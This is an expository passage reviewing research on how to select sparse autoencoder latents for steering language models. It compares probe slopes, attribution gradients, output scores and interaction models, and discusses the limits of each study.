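Guo and colleagues made this check on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with an SAE at one layer of each. The 8,828 prompts came from eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital, giving a word's antonym and adding two numbers. They used four fifths of the prompts to select latents and nearly all the rest to measure effects. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. For each latent, they fitted a separate least-squares probe to predict this output from the projection of the last token's activations onto the latent's decoder direction.

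They selected the latents with FDFI, which accounts for dependence between latents. It whitens the latents' activations, scores each whitened coordinate by its contribution to a ridge prediction, and converts those scores back into scores for the latents. For the selected latents, the first-order effect of steering was typically 3 to 5 per cent as large as the probe's slope implied, so accounting for dependence during selection didn't make the slope a good guide to the effect. The signs are harder to compare because many estimates are noisy, but they were opposite in 27 of the 141 cases where both quantities differed significantly from zero.

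The gradient predicted the effect of small steering steps almost perfectly, as expected, since it is the limit of the effect per unit of step size as the steps shrink. It was less accurate for larger steps. Moving the activations by as much as a latent's highest observed activation produced an effect that differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size in 4 to 24 per cent of cases, depending on the model. At five times that distance, the error was this large in 65 to 74 per cent of cases.

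They also ablated the selected latents one at a time. When this changed the output, the gradient's prediction had the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the probe's. The probe scores below 50 per cent because the researchers count a prediction of zero as wrong. It uses only the last token, so it predicts no change for a latent that is inactive there, although the ablation also removes the latent from earlier tokens.

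Probes that average over all the tokens avoided nearly all of these zeros, but their predictions still differed in sign from the first-order effect in 16 to 54 per cent of cases, and the effect was typically only 6 to 30 per cent as large as they predicted. The within-task correlation between the gradient's predictions and the real effects averaged 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but only about 0.6 in the two Gemma models.

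### Attribution as a selection criterion

These results suggest choosing latents for an intervention by their attribution. In each of 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues looked for the FDFI-selected latent that produced the largest response when steered. With steps as large as the highest observed activation, this latent ranked first by attribution in 16 combinations, by the FDFI statistic in three and by the probe's slope in one. Random choice would find it in about three. They computed attribution on the same prompts they steered, which may have improved its result.

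A second test used separate prompts for selection and ablation. For each of 28 combinations, the researchers used each method to choose up to ten latents and measured how much ablating the whole set changed the average output. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slope in every combination. The attribution sets also had larger effects than sets chosen by the mean difference between prompts with high and low output in 24 combinations, and larger effects than FDFI sets in 23. The average advantage over FDFI was not statistically reliable, and in Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets had the larger average effect.

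The set test favours attribution in one respect. The attribution sets maximise the size of the summed effect, so all their latents push the output in the same direction. The other methods rank latents by the strength of an association and ignore its sign, so their sets can mix latents that raise the output with latents that lower it, and the effects partly cancel. (Antverg and Belinkov's interventions similarly favoured the mean difference by construction.) A fairer test would have each method choose latents with the same expected sign. The researchers also caution that a larger effect on the answer's log-probability doesn't always mean a better intervention.

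The study covers one layer per model and has only 23 usable latent–task pairs for Llama. It leaves open whether the results hold for other models or for outputs longer than a fixed short answer, and how best to choose latents for large edits, where the gradient is a poor guide. A large first-order effect also doesn't show that a latent is necessary for a behaviour or its only cause.

### Choosing latents for steering

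Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, select latents by a strong intervention instead of a gradient. Their *output score* works as follows:

1. Convert the latent's decoder direction into a score for every token in the vocabulary, using the matrix with which the model produces its own predictions, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores.
2. Run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," while strongly amplifying the latent.
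3. Take the token from the list that the model now ranks highest, and compute $(1-r/|\mathcal V|)\,p$, where $r$ is its rank, $p$ its probability and $|\mathcal V|$ the size of the vocabulary.
4. Subtract the same quantity for the model without the intervention, which is close to zero for a neutral prompt.

They also define an *input score*, the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among the same 20. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, high input scores were typical in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were typical in the last third. Latents rarely had both. A latent in layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering with it either had no relevant effect or produced "school" repeatedly. A latent in layer 22 with an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81 made the model write fluently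 about hair. Choosing latents by the texts that activate them could therefore select many that steer the model poorly.

Steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the latent's list without selection, and 1.1 to 1.4 with only latents whose output score was at least 0.9. This test is partly circular because the output score measures how much amplifying the latent promotes tokens from the same list.

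The AXBENCH benchmark of Wu and colleagues provides a more independent check. When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1, the steering score on Gemma-2-9B rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. They report a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to the SAE scores that Wu and colleagues had reported, 0.191 and 0.140, which are much lower than the scores of their own unfiltered latents. The filtered averages also seem to leave out the concepts whose latents failed the threshold, which may be harder ones. Even the filtered latents scored well below a simple prompt, which scored 1.07 at both layers.

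Some screening may be possible without intervention. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) finds that some properties of a latent partly predict how consistent its steering effect is and how far that effect spreads to other latents. These properties include the latent's decoder direction, its co-activation with other latents and its direct effect on token scores. The finding is compatible with the limit on observation because some of these properties come from the weights.

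### Latents that back each other up

Attribution and the output score both rate one latent at a time, so they can misjudge sets of latents for much the same reason that ranking by mean difference can. Suppose two latents $a$ and $b$ are both on with activation 1. If the network's output is $\min(1,a+b)$, either latent alone is enough to produce an output of 1, but if the output is $ab$, both are needed.

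| Latents removed | Change if either is enough | Change if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | −1 |
| Both | −1 | −1 |
| Sum of the two single effects | 0 | −2 |

When either latent is enough on its own, ablating them one at a time makes both look irrelevant, just as single-feature scoring makes a suppressor look irrelevant. Attribution patching gives the same wrong results here, because the gradient is zero in the first network and 1 for each latent in the second. Gurnee and colleagues suggested this kind of backup as one possible reason disabling single neurons changed so little.

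Guo and colleagues give an example in which the effects of single latents do not add up. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, the gradient predictions for two sets of ten latents summed to increases of 0.18 and 0.32 standard deviations in the output. Ablating the sets instead lowered the output by 0.14 and 0.07, although ablating two latents individually on the same prompt had effects close to those predicted.

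The top $k$ latents may therefore not be the best set for steering. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, kept the 50 top-ranked latents and drew another 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 sets drawn this way steered better than the top 100. This is weak evidence by itself, because the best of 32 noisy results will often beat a single one.

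They then replaced some lower-ranked latents with latents whose decoder directions resembled those of higher-ranked ones. Success rates rose in all 24 combinations of model, ranking method and task, but the median gain was only 1.2 percentage points and the largest was 4.5. A latent that resembles one already in the set can still help steer the model, even though it may add little to a probe. Similar directions also sum to a longer vector than unrelated ones, so part of the gain may come from stronger steering.

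### How much of the response is interaction?

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured interactions directly:

1. For each prompt, take the 16 most active latents at one token.
2. Draw 384 random subsets of them. For each subset, remove the latents outside it and record an output, such as the model's preference for the correct verb form.
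3. On 256 of the subsets, fit an additive model with one effect per latent, and a pairwise model with a further term for each of the 120 pairs.
4. On the other 128, compute the share of the variation in the output that each model leaves unexplained.

In the example where either latent is enough, the additive model would leave a third of the variation unexplained. It would still give each latent an effect of 0.5, because it averages over subsets with and without the other latent. Removing latents in random groups can therefore reveal a backup that single ablations miss.

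In three models and on six behaviours, the additive model left only 1.5 to 8 per cent unexplained on the median prompt, at layers well into the network. The pairwise model ranked the held-out subsets better in all 18 settings, but it raised the average rank correlation only from 0.978 to 0.996. A low residual doesn't rule out strong backup between two latents, since their interaction can be a small share of the total when the other 14 latents have large effects of their own.

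The additive model left more unexplained at early layers, between 11 and 28 per cent on the three behaviours that Ma and colleagues traced through the network. The unexplained share probably falls towards later layers partly because fewer nonlinear steps remain. To test whether the latents themselves mattered, they divided the same total contribution into 16 random mixtures of the latents. The mixtures left more unexplained than the latents in every setting, but the difference ranged from almost nothing to 14 per cent for the mixtures against 2 per cent for the latents. The latents are therefore closer to separate working parts than arbitrary directions in the same space are.

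These experiments used latents chosen by activation size rather than by how well they predict a concept. Sets chosen by single-feature ranking could contain more backups, because the top-ranked features tend to carry the same signal.

Interactions were much larger when Ma and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with 16 latents from different layers. Earlier work had selected these latents because their activity correlates with correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Ma and colleagues steered with 1,024 combinations of the latents and recorded the accuracy on 1,400 questions. The additive model left 64 per cent of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and the pairwise model left 39 per cent. The rank correlation between predicted and real accuracy was 0.59 for the additive model and 0.78 for the pairwise model.

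Steering at one layer changes the activations that later layers receive, so the latents have more chances to interact. Accuracy also changes only when an answer flips, so it may be harder for any simple model to fit than a continuous score. In five of the test's 14 subjects, each with 100 questions, the pairwise model explained held-out combinations less well than the additive model did.
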